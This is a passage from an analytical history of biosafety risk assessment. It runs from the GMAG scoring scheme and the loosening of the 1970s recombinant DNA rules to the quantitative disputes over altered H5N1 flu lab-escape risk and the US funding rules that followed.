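According to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*, the Cambridge molecular biologist Sydney Brenner recommended graded risk categories to a British working party before the Asilomar conference produced similar ones. In 1976 the British government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) to advise on experiments case by case. It included scientists, representatives of other laboratory staff and members of the public. In the late 1970s GMAG adopted a scoring scheme that Brenner had devised.

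The scheme broke the path from an escaped organism to an injured person into three factors. UNIDO's *An International Approach to Biotechnology Safety*, a United Nations report from the 1980s, defines them. Access is the chance that escaped organisms enter a human body and reach cells that they can affect. Expression is the chance that the foreign gene works in its new host, for instance by making the host secrete a protein. Damage is the chance that the gene then causes physical harm in that body. The assessor gave each factor a power of ten and multiplied:

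score = access × expression × damage

The score determined which of four containment categories the experiment went into.

An invented example shows how this worked. Its figures and category limits are also invented, not GMAG's. A researcher wants to put the gene for a human hormone into a laboratory bacterium. Category 1, the least strict, covers scores below 1 in a billion. Category 2 runs from there to 1 in a million, category 3 from there to 1 in 1,000, and category 4 covers everything higher.

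| Case | Access | Expression | Damage | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor's best guess | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 2 |
| The hormone rarely harms anyone at this dose | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |
| The hormone always harms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 |
| Best guess, but with a feebler host | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |

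Uncertainty about damage alone can put the experiment in any of three categories, and so can smaller uncertainties about all three factors combined. If each best guess could be ten times too high or too low, the score could be anywhere from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000, which spans categories 1 to 3. An assessor who records only the best guesses gets category 2, with no indication of how uncertain that category is.

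Still, the scheme had advantages over the Asilomar levels. Two people who disagreed about an experiment could identify the factor they disagreed about and perhaps test it. A researcher could also see what a safer host would achieve. Taylor, in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*, a paper from about 1990, praises the scheme for giving assessors a consistent approach and thinks it contributed to the field's good safety record. He was not a neutral judge, because he was secretary of the committee that had replaced GMAG. Consistency also has limited value here, because laboratories that use the same scores for a given host will all reach the same category even if the scores are wrong by a factor of a thousand.

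The scheme's score also measured something different from the probability that a regulator would compare with p*. Going by UNIDO's definitions, it started after the escape and ended with harm to the body the organism had entered, so it left out how often organisms escape, whether the illness would spread and how many people it would kill. Those omissions may have been tolerable for a weakened bacterium making a hormone, but for a contagious virus, nearly all the expected harm lies in what the score leaves out.

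Cassata and de Chadarevian report that EMBO's committee advised other European countries against adopting the British scheme and campaigned to keep European rules in line with American ones. The committee may therefore have objected as much to a separate British system as to the numbers. The scheme nevertheless lasted about two decades in Britain. Although the government disbanded GMAG in 1984, all but one of its advisory notes stayed in force. In 1989 HSE made risk assessment a legal requirement, partly because it valued the scheme.

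The clearest criticism of the "Brenner Scheme" appears in the University of York's *Risk assessment & classification of GM activities*, which applies British regulations made in 2000 and says that an assessment under the scheme is no longer sufficient. The university says that in many cases the scheme did not reliably indicate the containment an experiment needed, especially once genetic changes became more complex. The scheme assessed whether a foreign gene would make a host strain more hazardous. If a researcher alters several of a virus's own genes, there may be no harmless host to start from and no single foreign product to score.

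### Why the rules loosened

In November 1977, when the American guidelines were less than eighteen months old, EMBO's committee called for a substantial relaxation. It cited a growing scientific consensus that copying genes in K12 was safe, and it thought the American rules for viral DNA were far too strict. The committee and the French authorities later approved an experiment with DNA from a human virus in a P3 laboratory, while the American rules still required P4 for such work.

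In January 1978, EMBO and NIH brought virologists to a three-day workshop at Ascot, near London. The virologists concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and in most cases less risky. NIH adopted most of their recommendations in the revised guidelines it released that December.

The Ascot argument cleverly avoided putting a number on the hazard. Virologists had long experience of handling viruses, and laboratories already had precautions for them. If the altered material is no more dangerous than the virus it came from, those precautions are enough, and the regulator doesn't need a probability for the new hazard. But the comparison sets an upper limit on the hazard only if the experiment cannot produce anything worse than the original virus. That seemed a reasonable assumption for pieces of viral DNA in a weakened bacterium, but for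 an experiment meant to give a virus new abilities, it would assume the very thing the regulator needs to establish.

EMBO had also arranged a direct test. Its researchers joined the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, to bacterial vectors and measured how well the products infected mouse cells in culture. None was as infective as polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less so. Reaching this result took about two years, partly because GMAG had to approve the protocol. The result was useful because polyoma DNA can infect mouse cells, so the experiment could have revealed a danger. But it covered only one virus, in cultured cells, with the vectors the team chose. It couldn't show what other genes would do, how altered bacteria would fare in sewers or soil, or how often people would catch anything from them.

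The team published its polyoma results in 1979, after the Ascot workshop and after NIH had revised its guidelines, so the results confirmed a change that NIH had already begun. EMBO's committee cited them in 1980 when it argued for a further "radical simplification" of the rules. American researchers, including two organisers of the Ascot workshop, were also running risk experiments, and UNIDO credits several such studies with lowering estimates of the risk.

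At first, the lack of accidents was weak evidence of safety. NZPA's *New rules for genetic biologists* (June 1978) reports that British researchers had voluntarily notified 100 experiments in the previous year. Even if none did any harm, the rule of three only puts the probability of harm below about 3% per experiment. The record grew quickly as the work spread to thousands of laboratories, and by the mid-1980s UNIDO could report no evidence of harm to people, animals or the environment. That is strong evidence against the early fears of frequent harm, though not against one-in-a-million events.

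A better understanding of disease probably changed most minds. Molecular biologists had started the debate, but specialists in infectious disease pointed out that turning a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one takes more than a change to one or two genes, and that such changes usually make the organism less fit to survive. Unlike the polyoma test, this argument applied to thousands of different experiments, so it gave people a reason to expect the clean record to continue. But Hamdallah Zedan of the UN Environment Programme told UNIDO that inserted DNA might still switch on a harmful gene that had been silent, although UNIDO found no case of this.

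The scientists who weighed the safety arguments also had something to gain from looser rules, though that doesn't make the arguments wrong. EMBO's committee planned its experiments partly to reduce regulatory constraints, and it feared that European researchers would fall behind American ones. In December 1977 EMBO's executive secretary, John Tooze, told an NIH hearing that the American rules were too strict, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that the rules still barred in the United States. Each side could therefore cite the other as a reason to relax its rules. Starting strict also had a drawback, because the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility that soon became obsolete.

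The revised American guidelines also moved the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions. This can reverse a decision even if no estimate changes. If half the experts put the probability of harm above p* and half below it, the regulator refuses when the researcher must prove safety and approves when the objector must prove danger. For ordinary work with K12, evidence justified the change, because the high estimates had become hard to defend. For rarer kinds of experiment, the change mostly determined which side would lose when neither could prove its case.

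*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that by 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proven generally safe and NIH's committee was turning to other matters. A few years later, the guidelines exempted an estimated 80–90% of experiments. NIH still required advance approval for some of the rest, including work with genes for certain deadly toxins. The common account that research removed the uncertainty is roughly right for most experiments, but for the dangerous minority NIH dealt with the uncertainty by keeping the approval requirement.

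### Case by case, with the same four words

The containment levels remained in use after the debate that produced them. Three decades later, Kimman, Smit and Klein (2008), in *Evidence-Based Biosafety*, reviewed the evidence that such measures protect people and the environment, and found that many practices still rested on experience and expert judgement. Under the British procedure that replaced Brenner's scheme, the assessor considers how the altered microbe might cause harm and how severe that harm would be, then how likely it is if someone is exposed. The assessor picks a provisional containment level, checks it against the planned work and the environment, and assigns a final class. Unlike Brenner's scheme, the procedure involves no multiplication. York describes the four classes as activities of no or negligible, low, moderate and high risk, almost the same words the Asilomar organisers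 used in 1975.

This is more sensible than forcing a complicated virus into three scores, but it makes disagreement harder to see. Two assessors who both write "low" may differ by a factor of a thousand without knowing it, whereas under Brenner's scheme they would have had to record the difference.

The World Health Organization has made a similar change. In an early edition of its laboratory biosafety manual, it sorted microbes into four groups by their danger to the individual worker and the community, though it recognised that a microbe's importance varies between countries. In the 2020 edition, it asks laboratories to assess the risk of each piece of work instead of basing precautions on the microbe's group.

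NIH may now follow. In March 2026 ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, urged it to work towards a unified, risk-based approach with fewer duplicated rules. On 19 August NIH published a draft policy to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines (*Request for Comment*, 2026), with comments due by 19 October. As of early October the policy remains a draft. It is separate from the funding policy for dangerous pathogen research that the government issued in July. The draft would cover laboratory work with natural microbes that cause human disease, as well as genetically altered ones. This fits what biologists learned in the 1970s, that the danger depends far more on the organism than on the technique.

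NIH also asks whether the four risk groups are still a useful starting point, particularly when a researcher is altering the microbe. The question is fair because a risk group describes the microbe before the experiment, and the experiment may be meant to change the properties that determined its group.

NIH's comparison of the current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026) shows that much of the change concerns who decides. At present, a research institution's biosafety committee needs NIH's approval to lower containment for any project. Under the draft, the committee could do this alone for microbes in risk group 2, while NIH would rule on first requests for groups 3 and 4, the most dangerous. A single committee member could approve some kinds of lower-risk work. These changes would save effort where nobody expects much harm, but when experts disagree about a case, the result may depend on which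 committee hears it.

The most valuable part of the draft for future risk estimates may be its requirement that institutions post all their incident reports on a public website, including minor ones that they need not send to NIH. At present, anyone can use freedom of information law to request the reports that institutions send to NIH. Public reports would make accidents much easier to count. To turn the count into a probability, someone would also have to record how much work the laboratories did without an accident.

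## Altered influenza viruses: disputed estimates and the official risk analysis, 2012 to 2016

Missing records of this kind were central to a dispute over bird flu. In 2012 two research teams reported that they had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely passes between people, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers usually use ferrets as stand-ins for people, so the results suggested that H5N1 could evolve to cause a human pandemic. Critics feared that the altered strains might escape and start one.

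In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethics paper that NIH commissioned, Selgelid (2016) describes what followed. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments from January 2012 to February 2013, although they had first planned to stop for 60 days (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In October 2014, after US government laboratories had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1, the Obama administration paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or enhanced properties. The pause covered work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to recommend a permanent policy, and NIH commissioned an analysis of the risks and benefits to inform it.

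### From four infections to a billion deaths

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause. They wanted people with no stake in the outcome to carry out a quantitative risk assessment, and to show that this was possible they worked through an illustrative calculation for altered flu viruses:

expected deaths = P(a worker is infected) × P(the infection spreads worldwide) × number of people infected × share who die

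For the first factor, Lipsitch and Inglesby used reports from American laboratories registered to hold microbes that the government lists as dangerous. Between 2004 and 2010 these laboratories reported four infections at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second strictest of four levels. An average of 292 laboratories were registered over those seven years, so there were four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They also used records from the BSL-3 laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work by one person.

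The second factor, the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak, came from models. One simulation gave 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying the first factor, 0.2%, by the wider range gives the best-known figure in the dispute, a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about 7 billion when Lipsitch and Inglesby made their estimate. H5N1 had killed nearly 60% of people with confirmed infections, and they assumed that a greatly weakened strain might kill 1%. They concluded that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and that each laboratory-year would therefore cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths.

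The lower figures are inconsistent, because a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths is 200 expected deaths, not 2,000. The mistake is probably in the 2 million, since 24% of 7 billion people, with 1% of them dying, is about 17 million deaths. If Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded that to 20 million and then dropped a zero, their other results follow. A 0.01% chance of 20 million deaths is 2,000 expected deaths, and the 0.05% chance they derive from the NIAID data gives the 10,000 they published. The top of the range is slightly low, since 38% of 7 billion people, with 60% of them dying, is 1.6 billion deaths. Recalculated from their own inputs, the expected toll is about 1,700 to 1.9 million deaths per laboratory-year.

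The top of this range is more than a thousand times the bottom, mostly because estimates of the share who die differ by a factor of 60 and estimates of the chance of spread by a factor of 12. The range leaves out the uncertainty in the infection rate. By the usual statistical formula, four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. The 2,044 laboratory-years also include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, but all four infections happened at BSL-3, so the true BSL-3 rate must have been higher than 0.2% if the reports were complete. Nobody outside the government could correct the rate, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collected the reports, had not published the number of BSL-3 laboratories.

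Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their figures might be too high. Most of this work took place in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories, workers might have had vaccines and antiviral drugs, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people.

### Thirty-three billion years

In January 2015 Ron Fouchier quantified those reasons in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He had led one of the two ferret experiments, at the Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam. Starting from the same CDC reports, he concluded that his laboratory would have an infection that spread to someone else "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years".

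He counted people instead of laboratories. About 10,000 people a year had access to the listed microbes, for a total of 70,000 person-years. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate of viral infections at less than 1 in 70,000 person-years. He then lowered that rate to account for vaccination, the drugs workers would take after any accident, and his laboratory's airtight cabinets, training and other precautions. The result was less than 1 infection in 10 million person-years, or less than 1 in a million years for a facility where ten people had access. Finally, he reduced the estimated chance of spread from between 5% and 60% to between 2.5 in a million and 3 in 100,000.

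Lipsitch and Inglesby give a probability per laboratory-year, while Fouchier gives his per person-year. Multiplied by the ten people in his laboratory, his final range is between 1 in 400 billion and 1 in 33 billion per year. Fouchier also estimates the probability of onward transmission, while Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that of a pandemic. But he began with their probabilities of worldwide spread and reduced them, so the estimates are similar enough in kind to compare. They differ by a factor of about 40 million at either end of the range.

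The table shows where that factor comes from.

| Fouchier's change | Divides the probability by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, taking none as "less than one" | 4 | The CDC reports |
| Ten people with access, against an average of 34 per laboratory | 3.4 | Size of his facility |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | 65% effectiveness in healthy adults |
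| Drugs after exposure prevent infection | 5 | 80% effectiveness |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing studies of virus shedding |
| Quarantine limits contacts | 100 | One contact at most, instead of about 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Ferret experiments, with an assumed size |
| All together | about 40 million | |

The three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, account for a factor of 100,000, and the remaining changes together contribute only about 400. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual safety measures worked, and he called his factor of 10 an assumption. He thought it conservative, and for a single measure it may have been. But he multiplied eight such factors, so if the true value of each were half what he used, the probability would be 256 times higher.

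The size of the dispute also depends on the unit. Compared by person-years in the CDC data, the estimates differ by a factor of 11 million instead of 40 million, because American laboratories gave access to more people than his did. Compared with the NIAID figure of 1% for each year of full-time work, the factor is 2 billion. Someone with access to a laboratory may work there for only a few hours a month, so a person-year of access can involve much less exposure than a year of full-time work. Lipsitch and Inglesby made this objection in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* and preferred the NIAID figure, which counts hours worked.

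### Which of the reductions hold up

Several of the other objections in their reply are convincing. When no viral infections have been observed, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of three divided by the number of laboratory-years, rather than one divided by that number. The calculation should also include only laboratory-years from BSL-3 virology laboratories. Even with all 2,044 laboratory-years, the limit would be 0.15%, hardly below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace.

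Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought he had counted vaccines and drugs twice. Many workers in the American laboratories already had vaccines and prompt treatment for the microbes they handled, so the 0.2% partly reflects that protection. Their objection is weaker if few of those microbes had good vaccines. They combined clinical estimates and estimated that virus shedding would fall 5- to 8-fold rather than 100-fold, and only if someone noticed the infection early and the drugs worked on the altered strain.

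Quarantine and drugs help only if somebody notices the exposure. In a simulation of an escape in the Netherlands, the chance that nobody would detect it was 5% to 15%. If 5% of infections go unnoticed, quarantine and drugs together cannot reduce the total risk more than 20-fold, even if they work perfectly in the other 95%. Fouchier's factors for shedding and quarantine multiply to a 10,000-fold reduction. Vaccination would still give some protection in the undetected cases, but far too little to make up the difference.

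An accident can also bypass all of the precautions at once. In 2014 CDC staff sent out samples of anthrax and Ebola that they wrongly believed to be inactivated. They also sent out a flu sample without knowing that it contained a dangerous bird flu strain. The recipients had no reason to wear extra protection or go into quarantine. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that such a mistake at a flu laboratory infects somebody elsewhere, and a 5% chance that the infection then spreads worldwide. The chance of a worldwide outbreak from this kind of mistake would be 1 in 20 million a year, more than 1,600 times Fouchier's highest figure. When a calculated probability is as small as his, nearly all of the real risk is likely to come from events that the calculation leaves out.

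Fouchier also disputed the estimated death toll. H5N1's 60% fatality rate was based on people ill enough to seek care, and he thought the true rate might be lower by orders of magnitude. Viruses adapted to one animal often become milder in others, and ferrets that caught his strain through the air had not died. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that only six ferrets had caught it that way, so the true death rate in ferrets could be as high as 46%. When researchers put the altered virus into ferrets' windpipes, all six died, as did those given the natural strain. Lipsitch and Inglesby also noted that Fouchier had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

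Their best argument is that the promised benefit also depends on results in ferrets being a good guide to people. Supporters said the experiments would help health agencies recognise natural strains likely to start a pandemic. If ferrets are a poor guide, the altered virus is less dangerous but the warning is also less useful. An assessor who lowers the probability of harm for this reason must therefore also lower the benefit B in the break-even formula p* = B/L. Fouchier had already argued, correctly, that ferrets remain useful for fundamental questions, but fundamental knowledge is a different benefit from early warning and probably saves fewer lives in the short run.

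The estimates differ so much that the choice between them would decide almost any application. Fouchier's highest probability, combined with the worst death toll of 1.6 billion, gives about 0.05 expected deaths for a year's work. The lowest recalculated figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby is 1,700 deaths. An assessor who expected a year's research to save 100 lives would therefore approve it using Fouchier's estimate but reject it using Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

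### Ten laboratories for ten years

A regulator also has to consider how many laboratories will do the work. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had imagined a moderate programme of ten laboratories running for ten years, with a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, set out the same calculation:

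P(at least one escape) = 1 − (1 − 0.002)^(10 × 10) = 18%

They put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at 1% to 30%, depending on how contagious the virus was, how the worker travelled and whether contacts went into quarantine. Multiplying this range by 18% gives roughly a 0.2% to 5% chance of such a pandemic over the decade.

Their headline figure of 27% comes from a worst case with an escape rate of 2.4% per laboratory-year. They took the rate from the Department of Homeland Security's first risk assessment of an animal disease laboratory planned for Manhattan, Kansas, which put the chance of a release leading to infection at 70% over 50 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories in ten years is 91%, and multiplying this by a 30% chance that an escape starts a pandemic gives 27%. But this counts several escapes as one. With 2.4 escapes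 expected, the probability of a pandemic is about 51%. However, the Kansas assessment was about foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, so its release rate is a poor guide to how often flu researchers infect themselves.

The department later revised its 50-year estimate for the Kansas laboratory from 70% to 0.11%, roughly a thousandfold reduction in the annual rate. A committee of the National Research Council (NRC) criticised both assessments. It thought that the risks could be significantly higher than the first one estimated, and that the second relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". Klotz and Sylvester trusted the committee because it had "no skin in the game". The committee's independence is a good reason to take its criticism seriously, but the committee didn't supply the missing error rates.

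Klotz also challenged Fouchier directly. According to Fouchier's *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* of April 2015, Klotz multiplied the infection rate by 300, for 30 laboratories working for ten years, and assumed a 10% chance of onward spread and 140 million deaths in a pandemic. Those assumptions give a 3 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic over the decade and an expected toll of 4,200 deaths, even with Fouchier's own infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year. Most of the remaining disagreement is over the chance of onward spread, which Klotz put at 10% and Fouchier at about 1 in 100,000, a 10,000-fold difference.

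Fouchier answered that just over a handful of laboratories had done this work, all with rigorous precautions, and that Klotz gave no scientific reason for the 10%. He did not think the CDC incidents affected his calculation, because nobody had become infected. He conceded that the factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu strains, and that safety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. Before NSABB's meeting on 5 May, Klotz then sent the board a detailed response, which appears in NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015).

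### What Rozell made of the gap

In July 2015, Rozell's *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* reviewed these estimates and predicted that the government's analysis would not settle the dispute. Some obstacles were technical. One author gave the probability of an escape, another the risk per laboratory-year and a third the risk per worker-year, and some gave single figures while others gave ranges. Rozell thought an official analysis could help most by making everyone use the same units. His own summary shows the need for this, because he reports Fouchier's 33 billion years as the interval between pandemics.

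A harder obstacle to remove was that the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. Fouchier considered the CDC mistakes irrelevant because they had infected nobody, involved no engineered bird flu and happened outside his type of laboratory. His critics thought the mistakes showed that people break or misunderstand safety procedures, and his calculation depended on whether they do. Data on more accidents would not resolve this, because the sides would still disagree about which ones to include.

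Critics and supporters of the experiments even drew opposite conclusions from facts they both accepted. At a symposium in December 2014, participants widely acknowledged that scientists could not yet predict a virus's behaviour from its genes. Critics concluded that the experiments had little practical value, while supporters thought this ignorance was the reason to continue them. Rozell regarded the choice between these views as a value judgement.

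He also defended what Fouchier said at the symposium after hearing Lipsitch's estimates: "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Risks with the same expected number of deaths can differ in ways that matter. Many people would want different policies for a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths and a 99.9% chance of one death, although the expected toll is the same. Fouchier published his own estimate about a month later.

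Rozell concluded that putting a number on something subjective only creates suspicion. He is right about the overall verdict, but he undervalues the breakdown into factors. Because Fouchier wrote out his reductions, his critics could dispute the factor of 10 and the two factors of 100, which they could not have done if he had only written "negligible risk". He conceded that one of the factors needed more work. Researchers could measure some of them, for instance by testing how often laboratory staff notice and report exposures.

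Rozell recommended inherent safety instead of trying to settle the probability. The idea comes from chemical and nuclear engineering, and it means removing a hazard rather than adding procedures to control it. In flu research, this could mean using less dangerous viruses, or studying changes that make a virus weaker. Rozell cites one team that altered flu viruses so that they could infect the laboratory animal but posed little risk to people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other ferret experiment, agreed that researchers could do some of the work this way. The whole range of estimates may then fall below the approval threshold, as with the weakened bacteria of the 1970s. The approach does not help with questions that scientists can answer only by making the dangerous virus.

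### The official analysis

NIH commissioned its analysis from Gryphon Scientific, an American consulting firm. The firm assessed the risk of accidents quantitatively, the risk of deliberate misuse semi-quantitatively and the benefits qualitatively.

The official risk analysis used fault trees and models of how disease spreads to assess accidents. A fault tree is used to calculate the probability of a rare event from the probabilities of smaller failures, like the method engineers use for reactor meltdowns. It traces an unwanted event, such as an infected worker going home, back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, such as a torn glove that the worker doesn't notice. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the separate routes. The models of spread are then used to estimate how often an outbreak would die out, and how many people it would affect if it didn't.

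The main difficulty was human error. A fault tree needs to include how often people spill samples, skip a step or fail to report a fever, and hardly anyone had measured this in biological laboratories. Gryphon judged that too little was known about human error there to estimate reliably how often accidents would cause infections. Accident records could not supply the missing information, because laboratories under-reported infections, many did not routinely test workers' blood for signs of unnoticed ones, and the public figures did not show how many BSL-3 laboratories there were. Lipsitch and Inglesby also quote an earlier review by Kimman and colleagues, which found that investigators could not identify the cause of most known infections.

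### Relative and absolute risk

Gryphon therefore mainly compared altered strains with unaltered ones. Let a be the accident rate, s the chance that an infection spreads widely and d the number of deaths if it does. The risk from a strain is a × s × d. If a laboratory handles both strains in the same way, the accident rate is the same for both and cancels out:

risk of altered strain ÷ risk of unaltered strain = (s₂ × d₂) ÷ (s₁ × d₁)

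If an alteration doubles the chance of spread and triples the deaths, the altered strain is six times as risky as the original, whether accidents happen once in 500 laboratory-years or once in 500,000. Gryphon could therefore estimate this ratio even though it lacked error rates.

A relative risk of this kind helps officials rank experiments, so that they can concentrate on alterations that add a great deal of risk rather than those that add almost none. It can also help them decide where stricter containment would do the most good. If the altered strain is no riskier than a natural one, they can use the Ascot argument and treat the two alike.

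Like the Asilomar levels, a comparison with the natural strain can't show whether the risk is acceptable. A sixfold increase matters far more if the natural strain is expected to cause 1,000 deaths a year than if it is expected to cause one in 10,000 years. The approval threshold applies to absolute risk, and estimating that still requires the accident rate. Treating the altered strain like the natural one is only as safe as the earlier decision to allow work on the natural one, and nobody had based that decision on a reliable probability either.

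The ratio also depends on the strain chosen for comparison. Natural H5N1 hardly spreads between people, so its s is close to zero, and a version that spreads well could be thousands or millions of times as risky. The same altered strain might be only slightly riskier than the 1918 flu virus, or even safer. If researchers keep the altered strain in a stricter laboratory than the comparison strain, the accident rates differ and no longer cancel.

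*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) nevertheless attributes an absolute estimate to Gryphon's report, a 0.002% to 0.1% annual probability that an accident in this type of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. The table compares this range with the other estimates, which are scaled to ten laboratories for one year. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the Gryphon range covers all US research of this type, however many laboratories were doing it.

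| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic in one year |
|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester, worst case | 1 in 14 |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Klotz and Sylvester, using the CDC infection rate | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 170 |
| Attributed to Gryphon, whole United States | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Fouchier (spread beyond the infected worker) | 1 in 40 billion to 1 in 3 billion |

The range attributed to Gryphon is lower than the critics' main estimates but much closer to them than to Fouchier's. Its lowest value is more than 60,000 times his highest. This counts against calling the risk negligible, especially since Gryphon estimated in its report that a laboratory outbreak of natural flu strains would kill 4 million to 80 million people.

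But a fiftyfold range can still be too wide to decide whether to approve the research. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people at one industrial site is 1 in 5,000 a year, which falls inside the Gryphon range. An official who applied that limit to the whole American programme would approve it at the low end of the range and refuse it at the high end. A limit for an accident that could kill millions would presumably be much stricter.

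### Misuse and benefits

Misuse was harder to quantify than accidents because it depends on what people want to do. Gryphon's report listed 24 crimes involving biological agents between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, many such incidents were hoaxes, threats or attacks without casualties. The crimes caused one recorded death, and only one of the terrorist incidents, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. An analyst can use this list to calculate how often small attacks occur, but not how often someone would steal an altered flu virus or recreate it from a published paper. Fouchier said that his laboratory could not disclose its security measures in detail, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking them.

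A semi-quantitative assessment can compare the routes to misuse and sort them into rough grades without giving each a probability. Gryphon concluded that the risk from misuse was about as serious as the risk from accidents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore doubled the American accident figure, then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of such research took place in the United States. Their worldwide range, 0.016% to 0.8% a year, is eight times the American range for accidents alone. They call their estimates highly uncertain, but a reader who sees only the final percentages could easily mistake a rough judgement about misuse for a measured rate.

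Gryphon Scientific relied partly on interviews to assess the benefits. Its *Interview guides for risk and benefit analysis of gain of function research* show that it asked about gaps in scientific knowledge of influenza, SARS and MERS, and in public health and medical capabilities. The answers could show whether an experiment addressed a real need, but not how many lives the results would save. Rozell reports that two speakers at the 2014 symposium, Baruch Fischhoff and Ronald Atlas, had warned of this difficulty, since nobody can predict what basic research will lead to. The benefits also depend on what happens outside the laboratory. A year into the 2009 flu pandemic, there was still enough vaccine for only a quarter of the world's population, so better knowledge of the virus would not necessarily have protected most people.

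Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the experiments should be judged by how much they would add compared with spending the same money on other work against flu. Lipsitch and Galvani listed safer alternatives, such as studying single virus proteins and developing vaccines that work against many strains. This comparison could sharply lower the benefit B. If a risky experiment would save 100 lives but a safe project with the same budget would save 90, only the ten extra lives count toward justifying the risk. Supporters of the experiments denied that the alternatives could answer the same questions. Without numbers for either side's claims, an approver could not calculate a break-even probability.

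### The board's recommendations

NSABB thus had no agreed probability of harm and no figure for the benefits when it wrote its recommendations. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes the board's January 2016 meeting, where many speakers begged it to give specific examples of experiments that researchers should or should not perform. Board members seemed receptive.

In his paper for the same process, Selgelid recommended against a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable studies. He proposed that officials judge how well a study does on eight considerations and place it on a spectrum of acceptability. The considerations include the importance of the research question, whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether safer research could do as well, and whether the risks are manageable. A spectrum suits a subject with so much uncertainty, but it doesn't tell officials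 at what point to stop funding.

The board completed its recommendations in May 2016. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board advised the Department of Health and Human Services to lift the funding pause once the department had a framework for minimising and managing the risks. The board wanted additional review before any decision to fund the small share of gain-of-function research that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Reviewers would have to judge whether the potential benefits justified the risks.

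NSABB set no numerical limit on the probability of a pandemic or on expected deaths. Ferret experiments would have exceeded a limit of, say, 1 in 100,000 per laboratory-year by Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate but not by Fouchier's, so the board would still have had to choose between the estimates. Without a limit, it could recommend a policy that both sides might accept, but reviewers who believed different estimates could apply that policy and reach opposite decisions without having to state the probability they had assumed.

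## US funding rules for dangerous pathogen research: thresholds stated in words, 2017 to 2026

When the government ended the funding pause in 2017, it followed the board's approach and set no numerical limit. Federal rules have since used phrases such as "reasonably anticipated" and "substantial risk" to determine which experiments need special review and which cannot receive federal money. These phrases serve as approval thresholds, and officials must decide whether each proposal falls above or below them. Two officials who agree that an experiment has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous virus can disagree about whether 10% is "substantial".

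### "Reasonably anticipated"

In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research*. The framework required NIH and the department's other funding agencies to refer a project they were considering funding to a departmental review group if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a microbe likely to spread uncontrollably among people and likely to cause significant illness or death, which someone had made more transmissible or virulent. The framework excluded natural strains, however dangerous, as well as surveillance and vaccine production.

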